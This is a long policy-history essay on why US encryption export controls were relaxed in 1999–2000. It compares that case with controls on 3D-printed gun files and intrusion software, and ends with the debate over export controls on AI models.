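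Hamre promised a significant research and development programme for the intelligence agencies and said that parts of the budget were secret. Cohen and colleagues wrote in the report to the president that the agencies would need new technical tools to cope with the rapid growth of encrypted communications, and asked Congress to pay for them. The National Research Council had recommended much the same in 1996, predicting that new technical capabilities would help intelligence collection more than promoting escrow would.

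Some of what followed became public in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about BULLRUN, a secret programme that cost about $250 million a year. Jarvis and Martin describe how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, used it to get past much of the encryption protecting online transactions and email. The agencies broke some encryption with supercomputers, worked with technology companies, tried to control international standards and inserted weaknesses into commercial products.

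The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption programs use to make keys. Researchers found a serious weakness in the method in 2007, and the New York Times reported in 2013 that the NSA had put it there deliberately. RSA, which Jim Bidzos had led in its fight against the export controls, used the method by default in one of its software libraries.

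Jarvis and Martin point out that this resembled key escrow, since in both cases the government wanted products whose encryption it could read through and other eavesdroppers could not. But escrow needed public consent. A programme that could secretly weaken a product made long keys much less of an obstacle, so limits on key length became less valuable.

It is harder to show that officials were counting on covert access in 1999, because nobody has established when BULLRUN began. According to a 2010 GCHQ document, the NSA had made an aggressive effort against internet encryption for the past decade, which puts the start at about 2000. Jarvis and Martin think the government may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. In that case, BULLRUN was a consequence of the policy change. Hamre's request for new tools shows that officials expected to need substitutes,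 but not that they knew these would work.

### Whether officials thought the harm small or unavoidable

Reno acknowledged that the new policy would do harm, and her remarks suggest that she took the danger seriously. She told reporters that the policy would make encryption more available, "which will mean that more terrorists and criminals will use encryption". She also said that encryption could make the difference between success and catastrophic failure when police were trying to stop a terrorist attack or find a kidnapped child.

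However, a control's benefit is only the harm it prevents. If strong encryption would cause great harm but the controls could stop just a tenth of it, they were worth keeping only if that tenth outweighed their cost. Officials might therefore have dropped the controls because they thought the total harm was small, or because they thought most of it would happen anyway. The Cipher Brief's description of a trade-off fits both explanations.

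Some of Hamre's statements suggest that he thought the harm was small, at least in parts of the market. He told the House Committee on Armed Services in July that the government had freed exports where it could tolerate the result. His main example was banks, which could buy strong encryption because regulators already gave investigators lawful ways to examine their transactions, so investigators often did not need to break the code.

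But Hamre saw "a considerable risk" that hostile people in the rest of the market would talk to each other in ways the government could not overhear, and he wanted to keep regulating that part. Eleven weeks later, in September, he endorsed a policy that opened most of it. Nothing he said then suggests that new evidence had made the risk look smaller.

When a reporter at the briefing asked Hamre what had changed, he answered that he had objected to the SAFE bill because it removed the technical review before export and the reports afterwards, and that the new policy kept both. This was true, but in July he had also warned against the release of the strongest encryption itself. He denied that the policy was a relaxation, calling it a simpler approach that would lead to fewer mistakes. Reno also answered "No" when a reporter asked whether the government was relaxing restrictions, although she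 had said minutes earlier that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls".

The evidence better supports the view that officials saw the harm as unavoidable. In July, Hamre agreed that he was trying to hold back a rising tide of technology, but said he wanted to keep it from becoming a tidal wave. In September he said the agencies would have had to develop new tools anyway. McNamara admitted that the NSA could not keep strong encryption from a determined adversary, and argued only that the controls kept it from most adversaries. In their report to the president, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the old balance had become "increasingly difficult" to preserve. They blamed the needs of electronic commerce, better foreign products, the growing number of software sellers and new ways of distributing programs.

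This evidence also includes Bruce McConnell's recollection that officials thought the horses were out of the barn. He was describing late 1997, but he was still working on the policy when it changed. Jim Steinberg, the deputy national security adviser, opened the September 1999 briefing by thanking McConnell as one of two staff members who had "really made this all possible".

The officials' public statements are flawed evidence because the officials had reason to exaggerate the danger in July, when they were trying to defeat a bill, and to sound confident that they could manage it in September, when they were defending a concession. Reno's warning about terrorists is persuasive because it did not help her sell the new policy, although it did help her argue for the Technical Support Center.

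Officials thought the spread of encryption was unavoidable in the long run, but neither Congress nor the courts had forced them to allow it by September 1999. McNamara had told Congress that summer that the controls still worked against most foreign adversaries. If the security agencies had believed that a few more years of delay would prevent a catastrophe, they would have had good reason to insist on that delay.

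Officials' support for the change suggests that they thought the extra harm from acting early was bearable, given the tools they expected to get in return. The controls probably would not have ended when they did without this judgement. But it was about whether a few more years of delay were worthwhile, so officials could make it and still believe that strong encryption would help terrorists.

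## What the timing and terms of the change reveal about its cause

Most people who explained why the controls ended had a reason to stress one cause over another. The rules are useful evidence because officials had to decide which products to free, in what order, and which restrictions to keep, and each of the four explanations implies different choices.

If leaked software was decisive, we would expect officials to have freed the most easily copied software first, especially free source code, and to have kept no restriction that a download could defeat. If they were giving in to industry, they should have freed the products that large companies sold. If they feared the courts, they should have freed published source code but kept the limits on finished products. And if they were weighing harms, they should have kept controls on the buyers and products that mattered most to the intelligence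 agencies, even if companies lost some sales.

### The rules of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration sorted encryption products mainly by how companies sold them and who was buying. A "retail" product had to be generally available, for example in shops or through large-volume online sales. It also had to be usable without much help from the seller, and its encryption could not be easy for users to change or tailored to a customer. Ordinary operating systems, home routers and free downloads could qualify, but the large routers and switches that carry traffic for whole networks could not.

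Once the bureau had reviewed a product and classified it as retail, a company could sell it with keys of any length to anyone outside seven countries: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The application had to describe the product's encryption methods, and the company had to send a copy to Fort Meade, Maryland, the NSA's headquarters. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days, the company could start selling to private customers. It could later lengthen the keys without another review by certifying in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

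Companies could also export non-retail products to private buyers after a review, but they needed a licence to supply foreign governments. "Government" included state research institutes and state-owned arms makers, but not telephone companies, banks, schools or hospitals. The bureau said it might look favourably on licence applications for civil uses such as paying pensions or collecting taxes. A company offering these products for download had to block foreign government addresses and make each recipient confirm that the software was not for a government.

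Companies had to report many of their exports twice a year, giving the buyer or distributor and the quantity. They did not have to report retail sales to individual consumers or free downloads. They had to report sales of large network equipment to foreign internet or telephone companies by the time of export. At the September 1999 briefing, a reporter asked why the government cared where a product went after it was exported. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, replied that the agencies needed to understand the environment in order to develop new tools (White House).

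Programmers could post source code without review if it was publicly available and they charged no fee for using it in commercial products. They only had to email the bureau a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The bureau expected this email to take five minutes. Programmers still could not knowingly send the code to the seven barred countries, but posting it where people there could download it did not count as doing so.

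### How the terms fit the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked software | Free the most copyable software first and keep nothing pointless | Freed sales to banks years before public source code; kept some rules that were easy to avoid |
| Industry pressure | Free commercial products | Freed retail products of any key length; kept licences for many government sales |
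| Court rulings | Free source code but not finished products | Freed both, and exempted public source code from review |
| Weighing of harms | Keep controls where the harm was greatest | Kept licences for governments and early reports on large network equipment, but freed products that criminals could buy |

The order of the concessions is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply gave up controls they could not enforce. The Congressional Research Service records that the Commerce Department eased the rules for banks in May 1997. Insurers, health companies, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms followed in 1998. These were identifiable customers, and the government could have gone on licensing sales to them. It did not ease the rules for free source code, which anyone could copy, until January 2000.

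The bureau also kept at least one restriction that was easy to avoid. Companies generally needed a licence to export a product with an "open cryptographic interface", which let customers add their own encryption. But the restriction did not cover publicly available source code, so a customer willing to use open-source software could get the same flexibility without a licence.

Even so, the line between retail and other products roughly matched what the government could enforce. A program that millions of people buy in shops is hard to keep from anyone. The government kept more control over equipment it could track, such as a large switch for a national telephone network, which goes to a known customer who may need the manufacturer's help to run it.

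That equipment also mattered most to the NSA. Diffie and Landau call the rules a clever compromise between business and intelligence, because national communication systems are the main target of American interception. The definition of retail therefore cannot show whether officials cared more about enforceability or harm.

The treatment of government customers is better evidence that officials cared about harm. If a foreign bank and a foreign ministry ordered the same customised product, the government could license one sale as easily as the other, but it required a licence only for the ministry. Industry had no reason to want this distinction, but the intelligence agencies did. When a reporter asked why the licences for government sales would remain, Commerce Secretary William Daley gave a vague answer about foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it."

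The rules gave the police much less. A drug gang outside the seven barred countries could now buy strong retail encryption from an American company. Diffie and Landau point out that officials had publicly defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, although most American interception targeted foreign countries. If officials were weighing harms in 1999, they gave more weight to losing intelligence about governments than their public warnings about crime suggested.

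Freeing retail products fits industry pressure best. The Congressional Research Service thought the new policy had satisfied industry but not privacy groups. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU said in *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* that the change would benefit industry and leave ordinary computer users "out in the cold" unless they also got protection against illegal searches. The Bureau of Export Administration listed 19 comments on the January rules, most of them from companies and trade groups, including IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup. But companies did not get everything they wanted, since many foreign governments were valuable customers.

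The courts may explain the exemption for public source code. Officials did not mention the exemption at the September briefing, four months after the appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department loosened several parts of its first plan after criticism, including the rules on source code. The law firm Steptoe and Johnson (2000) reported in a newsletter on 5 January that the department had shown selected industry groups a revised draft that relaxed the limits on exporting source code.

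The bureau said it made the exemption partly to take account of open-source development. It still maintained that it controlled encryption software for what the software did on a computer and not for any ideas it expressed, an argument that had failed in Bernstein's case. These statements prove little about motive, because government lawyers would hardly have said in a regulation that they expected to lose in court.

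### Why the change came in September 1999

PGP had been abroad for eight years by 1999, so leaked software alone cannot explain why the change came then. The appeals court had ruled in May, and the SAFE bill, which would have loosened the controls by law, was waiting for a vote in the House. Both came so soon before the announcement that they look like causes of it.

But the date also fit a schedule set a year earlier. When Vice President Gore announced the concessions of 16 September 1998, he called for a review of the policy within a year, according to Jim Steinberg, the deputy national security adviser. The administration announced the results on 16 September 1999. By then, Steinberg and John Podesta, the president's chief of staff, had led talks between the agencies for two years. Both the talks and the plan for a review predated the appeals ruling and the 1999 version of the SAFE bill.

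The review explains why officials decided that month, but not why they conceded so much. They could have offered another limited relaxation, as they had the year before.

The appeals ruling did not force them to go further by September. The day after the ruling, the Department of Justice (1999) announced that the export rules remained in full effect. The ruling could not take effect for at least 45 days, and a request for a rehearing would delay it further.

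The House vote was a more immediate threat, even though the bill was unlikely to survive a veto. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in to avoid losing control of the policy to Congress. The officials' behaviour is consistent with this, since they announced much of what the bill's supporters wanted while Steinberg and Hamre both threatened a veto of any bill that went too far.

For several years, the growth of online commerce had been increasing the amount of business that licence delays and refusals could affect. In fiscal year 1999 the government approved 1,517 applications to export encryption, worth about $3.7 billion, according to the Bureau of Export Administration. That total excludes the many products that no longer needed an individual licence.

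### The agreement at Wassenaar

The effectiveness of US controls also depended on foreign governments. In December 1998 the United States seemed to have won their support when the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. Members had previously been free to export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In the Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998), the American envoy David Aaron said the agreement went "a long way toward leveling the playing field" for exporters. Diffie and Landau call it a coup and write that it looked as if the export restrictions would stay.

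The German government described the same agreement as a defeat for Washington. In its press release, translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), it emphasised that the United States had failed to make looser controls depend on key recovery. Another English version, *Export control for encryption technology loosened*, says there would be no export ban on encryption products. Both governments had a case, because the agreement closed a large gap in the controls but also freed products with keys of up to 56 bits and left each country to decide which stronger exports to approve.

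The agreement also did little to restrict free software. IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact* reported that it exempted programs in the public domain. At the end of May 1999, Reno, the US attorney general, complained to her German counterpart in her *Letter to Federal Secretary of Justice Herta Däubler-Gmelin* that some members still did not control encryption software distributed over the internet. She warned that unless governments dealt with this, the internet would "render Wassenaar's controls immaterial".

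Reno had reason to make the problem sound urgent because she was trying to persuade Germany to tighten its rules. But her letter shows that less than four months before the September announcement, a senior official thought the new agreement would fail without more help from allies. That help was unlikely. Telepolis' *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet* reported that Washington was unhappy with Europe's liberal export policies and was already lobbying to change them.

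### France and the Echelon reports

France had some of the strictest encryption rules in Europe and had supported the American position on key escrow. On 19 January 1999, six weeks after the Wassenaar agreement, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that people in France could freely use encryption with keys of up to 128 bits instead of 40. He promised to remove the remaining limits on its use and to end compulsory key escrow. The speech is in *France Allows 128 Bit Crypto* (Young, 1999), a message to a cryptography mailing list. He said encryption was essential protection against electronic spying, and that France's 1996 law severely restricted its use without helping the authorities fight crime effectively.

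French officials also worried about falling behind. The next day the finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, told the Assemblée nationale that France needed to join the leading countries in online commerce. Two months earlier, a member of the assembly had complained that many companies seemed to ignore the rules completely and that uncontrolled products were spreading fast (Martin-Lalande, in *Question écrite n° 21359*). The government replied in May 1999 that it wanted to avoid isolating France from its main partners.

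France is a useful comparison because its government faced no First Amendment rulings or SAFE bill. It still concluded that strict limits did too little against crime and harmed commerce too much. Its new policy also resembled the American one, since Jospin promised investigators better technical tools and a law requiring people to hand over readable copies of encrypted documents. The French case supports the view that lost business and poor enforcement mattered more than American court cases. However, France was giving up limits on the domestic use of encryption, and it kept export controls on keys longer than 56 bits.

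Diffie and Landau attribute much of Europe's change of attitude to Echelon, a signals intelligence network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. According to an April 1999 report for the European Parliament, Echelon targeted major commercial communication channels, especially satellites. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying to help American companies. The US government denied giving companies secret intelligence, although it said it used intelligence to help them against foreign bribery. Governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed, Diffie and Landau write, that they needed it to protect against American eavesdropping.

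That account is plausible, but the April report cannot have caused France's reversal three months earlier. Jospin's speech shows that worries about electronic spying were already affecting policy. The Echelon reports are more likely to have influenced what the European Union did next.

### Europe moves first

On 22 June 2000 the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000), a common system for exporting dual-use goods. It largely ended encryption export controls within the EU and for close trading partners such as Japan, Switzerland and the United States, but kept some cryptographic items on a list of strategic goods. European companies could now sell more freely to governments in these countries than American companies could.

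The United States responded 25 days later, on 17 July, by dropping the separate treatment of government customers in the EU and eight other countries. The White House said the change would "track with" the European rules. Agence Europe's *American authorities authorise export of encryption products and technologies to the Union* (2000) also described the Americans as aligning themselves with the EU.

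Companies had already pushed for this. Some had warned before January that Europe might free its exports, and the Commerce Department had promised in the January rules that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if it did. Comments on those rules repeated the demand, according to the Bureau of Export Administration.

This is the clearest case in which foreign competition changed American policy. Ten months earlier, the Defense Department had insisted on keeping the licences for government sales. The court rulings were about source code and did not require the government to drop these licences. Officials may have found it easier to drop them because most of the countries were allies. Officials still required a licence to sell non-retail products to governments elsewhere.

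When an allied government relaxed its rules, American controls became less effective and lost American companies more sales. Suppose the United States bars its companies from selling strong encryption to 100 foreign customers, and 20 of them can buy it from an allied country. The control keeps encryption from 80 customers and sends 20 sales to foreign rivals. If the allies then relax their rules so that 80 of the customers can buy it elsewhere, the control keeps encryption from only 20 and sends 80 sales to rivals. The number of customers denied encryption per lost sale falls from four to a quarter.

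These numbers are invented, but they show how a control can quickly stop being worthwhile even if foreign supply grows gradually. In early 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration claimed that encryption controls "can be very effective" because only a few countries could make highly sophisticated products, and those countries generally shared American concerns. This argument depended on allied support, so it weakened as those countries began to act differently.

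Most of this had not yet happened in September 1999, however. The EU had not acted, and France still controlled exports of strong encryption. The loss of allied support therefore directly explains the July 2000 concession, but it could have influenced the September decision mainly through what officials expected.

### The explanation that remains, and the papers that could test it

The evidence best supports a combination of industry pressure, growing foreign supply and the intelligence agencies' judgement about harm. Industry pressure explains why the administration freed retail products. Foreign supply strengthened the companies' case and left the agencies less to gain by resisting. The agencies' judgement explains why the government kept the licence requirement for exports to foreign governments, though industry would have preferred to end it.

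Each of these was probably necessary for a change as large as the one in September 1999. If the agencies had thought retail products were as dangerous as encrypted government networks, for example, they would probably have insisted on licences for both. Leaked software was not enough by itself, and the courts probably affected little beyond public source code.

Diffie and Landau add that the military wanted to save money by buying commercial software with strong enough encryption instead of custom products. This would have made the change less costly for the Defense Department, but it does not show that the department would have proposed the change without pressure from industry.

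The papers of the group that Steinberg and Podesta led could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. The first draft of the new strategy, which Hamre said came from the national security agencies, would be the most valuable. If the agencies wrote it before May 1999, the appeals ruling did not prompt it. If it already freed retail products of any key length, the agencies had accepted most of the change before other departments asked for it. A much narrower draft would suggest that the White House or the Commerce Department pushed them further.

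Vice President Gore's papers might show whether his campaign influenced the decision. Reno could remember only about two meetings with him on the subject. The Justice Department's legal advice could show whether fear of a Supreme Court ruling led the government to exempt public source code.

The NSA's forecasts would help most with the question of harm. They could show how much intelligence the agency expected to lose if the controls ended in 1999, and how much of that it expected to lose within a few years even if they stayed. Researchers would need to read them alongside the government's evidence on foreign products, which President Clinton, in his 1996 order, treated as too sensitive to disclose.

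## Whether a graver harm would have saved the controls

The security agencies accepted the end of the controls in 1999 partly because they did not think a few more years of delay was worth the drawbacks. A worse danger might have changed their minds. One objection is that the size of the harm is irrelevant if a control prevents none of it. A government that cannot keep a program from a terrorist gains nothing from a licensing rule, however many people the terrorist plans to kill.

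That objection is correct about a control that prevents nothing, but the encryption controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, even though they did little to stop a determined buyer. When a control prevents part of a harm, the size of the harm matters a great deal.

### A simple calculation

A formula can illustrate this:

net benefit = eH − C

H is the expected harm without the control, which combines the harm's likelihood and severity. The control averts a share e of that harm and costs C. The numbers below are invented.

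| Expected harm (H) | Share averted (e) | Cost (C) | Net benefit (eH − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 5 | −3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 | +15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5 | −4 |

In the first row, a leaky control averts a fifth of a modest harm, and its burdens outweigh that benefit. If the harm is ten times as large, the same control is well worth having. But if the control averts only a hundredth of the larger harm, its burdens again outweigh the benefit.

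The control breaks even when e, the fraction of the harm it prevents, equals its cost C divided by the harm H. If the control costs 5, it must prevent half of a harm of 10, but only a twentieth of a harm of 100. If it prevents none of the harm, no harm is large enough to justify it.

The value of e depends on how much harm a control averts, which can differ from the share of copies it stops. A rule might keep a program from 99 of the 100 people who want it and still avert almost no harm, if the hundredth is the only one who would do any damage. A control can also stop few copies and still avert much of the harm. By the mid-1990s anyone abroad could get PGP, but most people still sent email that the NSA could read.

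The formula describes when a control is worth having, not when a government will keep it. A government can keep a control that prevents almost no harm, either because the burden falls on a few people with little influence or because no official wants to be blamed for ending it. It can also drop a control that still works if compliance costs powerful companies enough money.

### How the kind of harm changes the answer

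The formula treats the harm and the share averted as separate numbers, but a graver harm can change how well a control works.

A graver harm can make an export control work better. Much of the leakage in the 1990s came from people who did not share the US government's view of the danger. Germany licensed exports that the United States refused, and programmers posted code without asking permission. If strong encryption had been as dangerous as nerve gas, Germany would probably have refused those exports too, fewer programmers would have posted the code, and courts might have accepted stricter rules.

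American officials connected encryption with mass killing. According to Jarvis and Martin, privacy activists expected President Clinton to relax the controls in 1993, and a main reason he did not was fear that terrorists would use encryption. Clinton told the United Nations that year that growing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium increased the danger of nuclear terrorism. John Perry Barlow, an activist who opposed the controls, believed that Clinton and Gore thought such plots were more likely to succeed if encryption hid them. He was guessing at their motives, but fear of terrorism does seem to have helped the controls survive in 1993. It did not persuade enough allies to adopt the same policy. Encryption could help hide a bomb plot but not carry it out, and the same software protected banks.

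A graver harm can also require a much more effective control, especially if one person can cause it. The NSA could tolerate a few skilled users of PGP, and Stewart Baker said it worried far more about large vendors, because it lost more intelligence as more people used encryption. If a control kept 90 per cent of foreign messages readable, the agency could still read much of what it wanted.

Suppose instead that 20 groups abroad would each use a program to cause the same catastrophe, and that a control has a 90 per cent chance of stopping any one of them. On average it stops 18 of the 20, but the chance that it stops all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the catastrophe will probably happen anyway. Even a control with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each group has an 18 per cent chance of letting at least one through. The calculation also overstates how well a control on software would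 work, because it assumes that each group must get the program separately, when the first to get a copy could give it to the other 19.

To stop every copy from leaving the country, the government would also have had to restrict what Americans gave one another at home, because any American with a copy could send it abroad in seconds. Such restrictions would have affected far more people than the export rules did and raised harder constitutional questions.

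Whether a graver harm would have saved the encryption controls in 1999 depends on which harm had been worse. If the NSA had expected to lose much more intelligence from the everyday use of strong encryption, it would have had good reason to insist on keeping the controls, because they still affected the products of large American companies. That would probably have delayed their relaxation by some years, but it would not have saved them indefinitely, because foreign companies and open-source programmers were reducing the share of the harm that the controls could prevent.

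If officials had feared a catastrophe that one group could cause with one program, they might well have kept the controls. But the controls would have prevented very little, because such a group could already get strong encryption elsewhere.

### Encryption after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 are a partial test, because fear of terrorism rose sharply while encryption software remained as easy to copy as before. Two days later Judd Gregg, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, asked for government access to encrypted messages. In *H.R. 2500*, a Senate debate on a spending bill, Gregg (2001) said that encryption makers had a duty as citizens to help investigators obtain keys under court supervision. He complained that they had refused, mostly for competitive reasons.

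On 19 September, Gregg (2001) suggested in *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* that a company selling encryption anywhere in the world should have to meet American security needs if it wanted to sell anything in the United States. This was closer to compulsory key escrow than to an export control. An export licence could not restrain a German company selling to a customer in Brazil, but the threat of losing the American market might. That threat would not have deterred volunteers who gave their software away, because they had no sales to lose.

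Many Americans were receptive to restricting encryption. On 13 and 14 September, pollsters working for Newsweek asked 1,001 adults whether they would favour reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, even if this might infringe on privacy and affect business. Fifty-four per cent said yes and 39 per cent said no, according to an employee of the polling firm who sent the full wording to the mailing list Politech (2001). Declan McCullagh (2001), who ran the list, reported that 72 per cent thought laws against encryption would be at least somewhat helpful in preventing similar attacks.

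The objections were the same as in the 1990s. HITB's *Proposal limit crypto draws heat* quotes a critic, named only as Lewis in the surviving passage, who said terrorists could still get encryption elsewhere. In the same article, Scott Schnell of RSA Data Security warned that a terrorist who obtained a key to the back door could compromise a whole company.

On 1 October, Fisher reported in *Escrow* (2001) that lawmakers were seeking support for Gregg's draft, which would require users to give a copy of their private keys to the government or a trusted third party. Two weeks later, Gregg's spokesman told McCullagh that the senator had "no intention" of introducing a bill (*Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*, 2001). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had written a letter against the idea, welcomed the decision (CCIA, 2001). According to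 Diffie and Landau, neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress had joined Gregg.

Public fear after the attacks, even with majority support for limits on encryption, was not enough to bring those limits back, though evidence of a graver harm from encryption itself might have been. Diffie and Landau say there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. They add that the agencies already knew about the terrorist threat when they accepted the looser export rules, and that investigators seemed to learn more from who was contacting whom than from listening to calls. The public's estimate of the danger from terrorism therefore rose much more than the harm officials could expect an encryption law to prevent. Gregg also proposed a new burden on products millions of people already used, which is politically harder than keeping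 an old rule. If the attacks had come in 1998, when the key-length limits were still in force, they might have delayed the relaxation.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

The government has kept an export control on files for 3D-printed guns, although they are as easy to copy as PGP. The harm from these files lies between the two kinds described above, because one person with one file can make a gun and kill someone, but the total number of deaths depends on how many people do it. A control that some people evade could still save lives if it discouraged those who would not search hard for the files.

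In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The gun has no serial number and police cannot trace it, Krause (2026) noted for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. People downloaded the files 100,000 times in the first two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. The State Department, which considered the files munitions data, then told the company to take them down. Cody Wilson, the gun's inventor and the company's head, complied but doubted that anyone could remove the files from public access altogether. The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, refused to remove its copies.

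Defense Distributed sued, and the government argued that posting the files would help terrorists and criminals abroad and make it easy to evade arms controls. A judge in Texas refused to suspend the rules while the case went on. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld that decision, partly because releasing the files could do permanent harm to national security. The wide circulation of the Liberator did not persuade either court that the rules had become pointless.

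The government then gave up a case it was winning. On 29 June 2018 it agreed to a settlement that would have allowed unlimited distribution of the files online, according to Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. Ferguson sued, and a federal judge blocked the release on 31 July, the day before Defense Distributed planned to publish. Shapiro (2018), in *Yes, Washington, First Amendment Even Protects Firearm Blueprints*, objected that the judge had found a risk of irreparable harm even though the files had been easily available for years. Courthouse News later reported that a dissenting appeals judge, Whaley, had asked why the government "suddenly and secretly changed course" after its court victory.

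The files and the danger had not changed much by the summer of 2018. The Trump administration wanted to end the control and the state governments wanted to keep it, so whether it survived depended more on politics and lawsuits than on new evidence that it worked.

The administration was also moving most non-automatic guns from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Commerce normally exempts anything published online, so its first proposal, in May 2018, would have freed the gun files as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the final rule, changed this after many members of the public objected. The bureau conceded that the military usefulness of printed guns was "not significant", but worried that traffickers, terrorists and other dangerous groups could make untraceable guns and so undermine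 American efforts to help other countries control firearms.

Some commenters on the proposal argued that gun designs were already too widely available for a control to be practical. The bureau agreed that much of the information was public and did not control books or magazines. It also let Americans hand or mail the files to each other inside the country. It controlled only files posted on the internet that were ready for a machine to use to make a complete gun, or its frame or receiver, the main parts that hold the others together. Everytown, a gun-control group, called the rule inadequate in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*. The rule's wording seems to exclude design files that the user must first convert into instructions for a printer.

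A court order kept the files under State Department control until 26 May 2021, when an appeals court's decision allowed the transfer to take effect, according to the Federal Register (2021). Since then, posting a covered file has counted as releasing it to every country and has required a licence, as International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains. The provision was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, where it follows the paragraph that sets the conditions for publishing encryption software.

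The control has had some effect, but it has not contained the files. Defense Distributed, the best-known American publisher of gun files, began publishing on its website again in 2020. According to Krause, it now screens visitors and does not send files to people outside the United States. But the control does not affect copies downloaded in 2013 or files on foreign websites. The bureau's main argument was about what might happen if it left the files uncontrolled. To show that the control works, the bureau would need evidence that fewer people abroad had made guns, and the company's screening does not provide that.

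The control on gun files has probably lasted partly because it costs businesses little. Few of them make much money from gun files, but many sell guns. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) cancelled most of the tighter limits on gun exports that the Biden administration had introduced the year before. Manufacturers had estimated that those limits would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales, and some commenters said foreign competitors would fill the gap. The bureau agreed that the burden was too great for the security benefit, so lost sales had again helped to loosen a control. It amended nine parts of the export regulations, but not the part that contains the provision on gun files, which is easier to evade than the limits on guns.

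A stricter New Jersey law makes it a crime to give files for printing guns to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. In February 2026 Krause and two other judges upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge. They held that the First Amendment does not cover code with a purely functional use, and that the company had not said enough about what its files expressed. The ruling did not depend on how dangerous printed guns were, so it is not an example of a court upholding a control because the harm was grave.

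Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to review the case, and the law remains in force in the meantime (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). In September the court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the justices take the case, they could decide how far the free-speech argument from the encryption cases protects code that controls a machine.

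### Tools for breaking into computers

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", which they defined as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the computer follow outside instructions. Researchers had found that governments were using commercial spyware from European companies against their critics. Bahraini activists had received spyware from the British-German company Gamma, and journalists in Morocco had received spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team.

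The members controlled the systems that customers use to create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the spyware that ends up on a victim's device. Software already in the public domain stayed exempt.

The control on technical knowledge caused the most trouble. An engineer fixing a security flaw often needs to know exactly how an attacker could exploit it, and the same information can help someone write intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. Their objection concerned security as well as sales, because a delayed warning gives attackers more time.

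The department did not put that proposal into effect, and the United States went back to renegotiate the control with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of technical information for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The Commerce Department issued new rules in October 2021, which took effect the following March. They let companies make many exports without individual licences but were stricter about sales to certain governments. The control survived, but only after the members narrowed it, and the United States took more than eight years to apply it. European Union countries had applied the original version since the end of 2014.

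Spyware code has spread too. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, including source code, and no licensing rule could get them back. But a police force or spy agency usually needs more than a copy of the program, because phone and computer makers keep fixing the flaws it exploits. The customer needs a supplier who can find new flaws, update the product and help run it. Officials can still require a licence for that continuing service after the code leaks.

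Governments have sometimes used this power. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general licence to sell to many countries, so the company had to apply for permission for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with supplying spyware to Turkey without a licence. The group sold the spyware that Gamma had marketed.

These cases show that the control could restrain particular companies, but not that it made dissidents safer overall. Italy had originally given Hacking Team the general licence. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, licensed the NSO Group to export Pegasus spyware, which researchers later found on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries. A control is easier to enforce when the seller needs a licence and the customer needs regular updates,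 but it protects dissidents only if the licensing government is willing to refuse the sale.

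## What the encryption case implies for controls on AI

People who doubt that export controls can work on AI often point to encryption. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how countries depend on foreign AI, states the usual lesson, that governments struggle to control software that people can copy and share at almost no cost. If so, controls would work little better on more dangerous software, because a file that helps people break into computers is as easy to share as one that encrypts email.

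Michael Aaron Cody takes this further in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus. Cody accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China's progress in advanced computing, and that chips can be controlled because they are heavy, come from a few producers and are hard to smuggle in bulk. But Cody thinks controlling a trained AI model is unworkable because it is a file that anyone can send in seconds.

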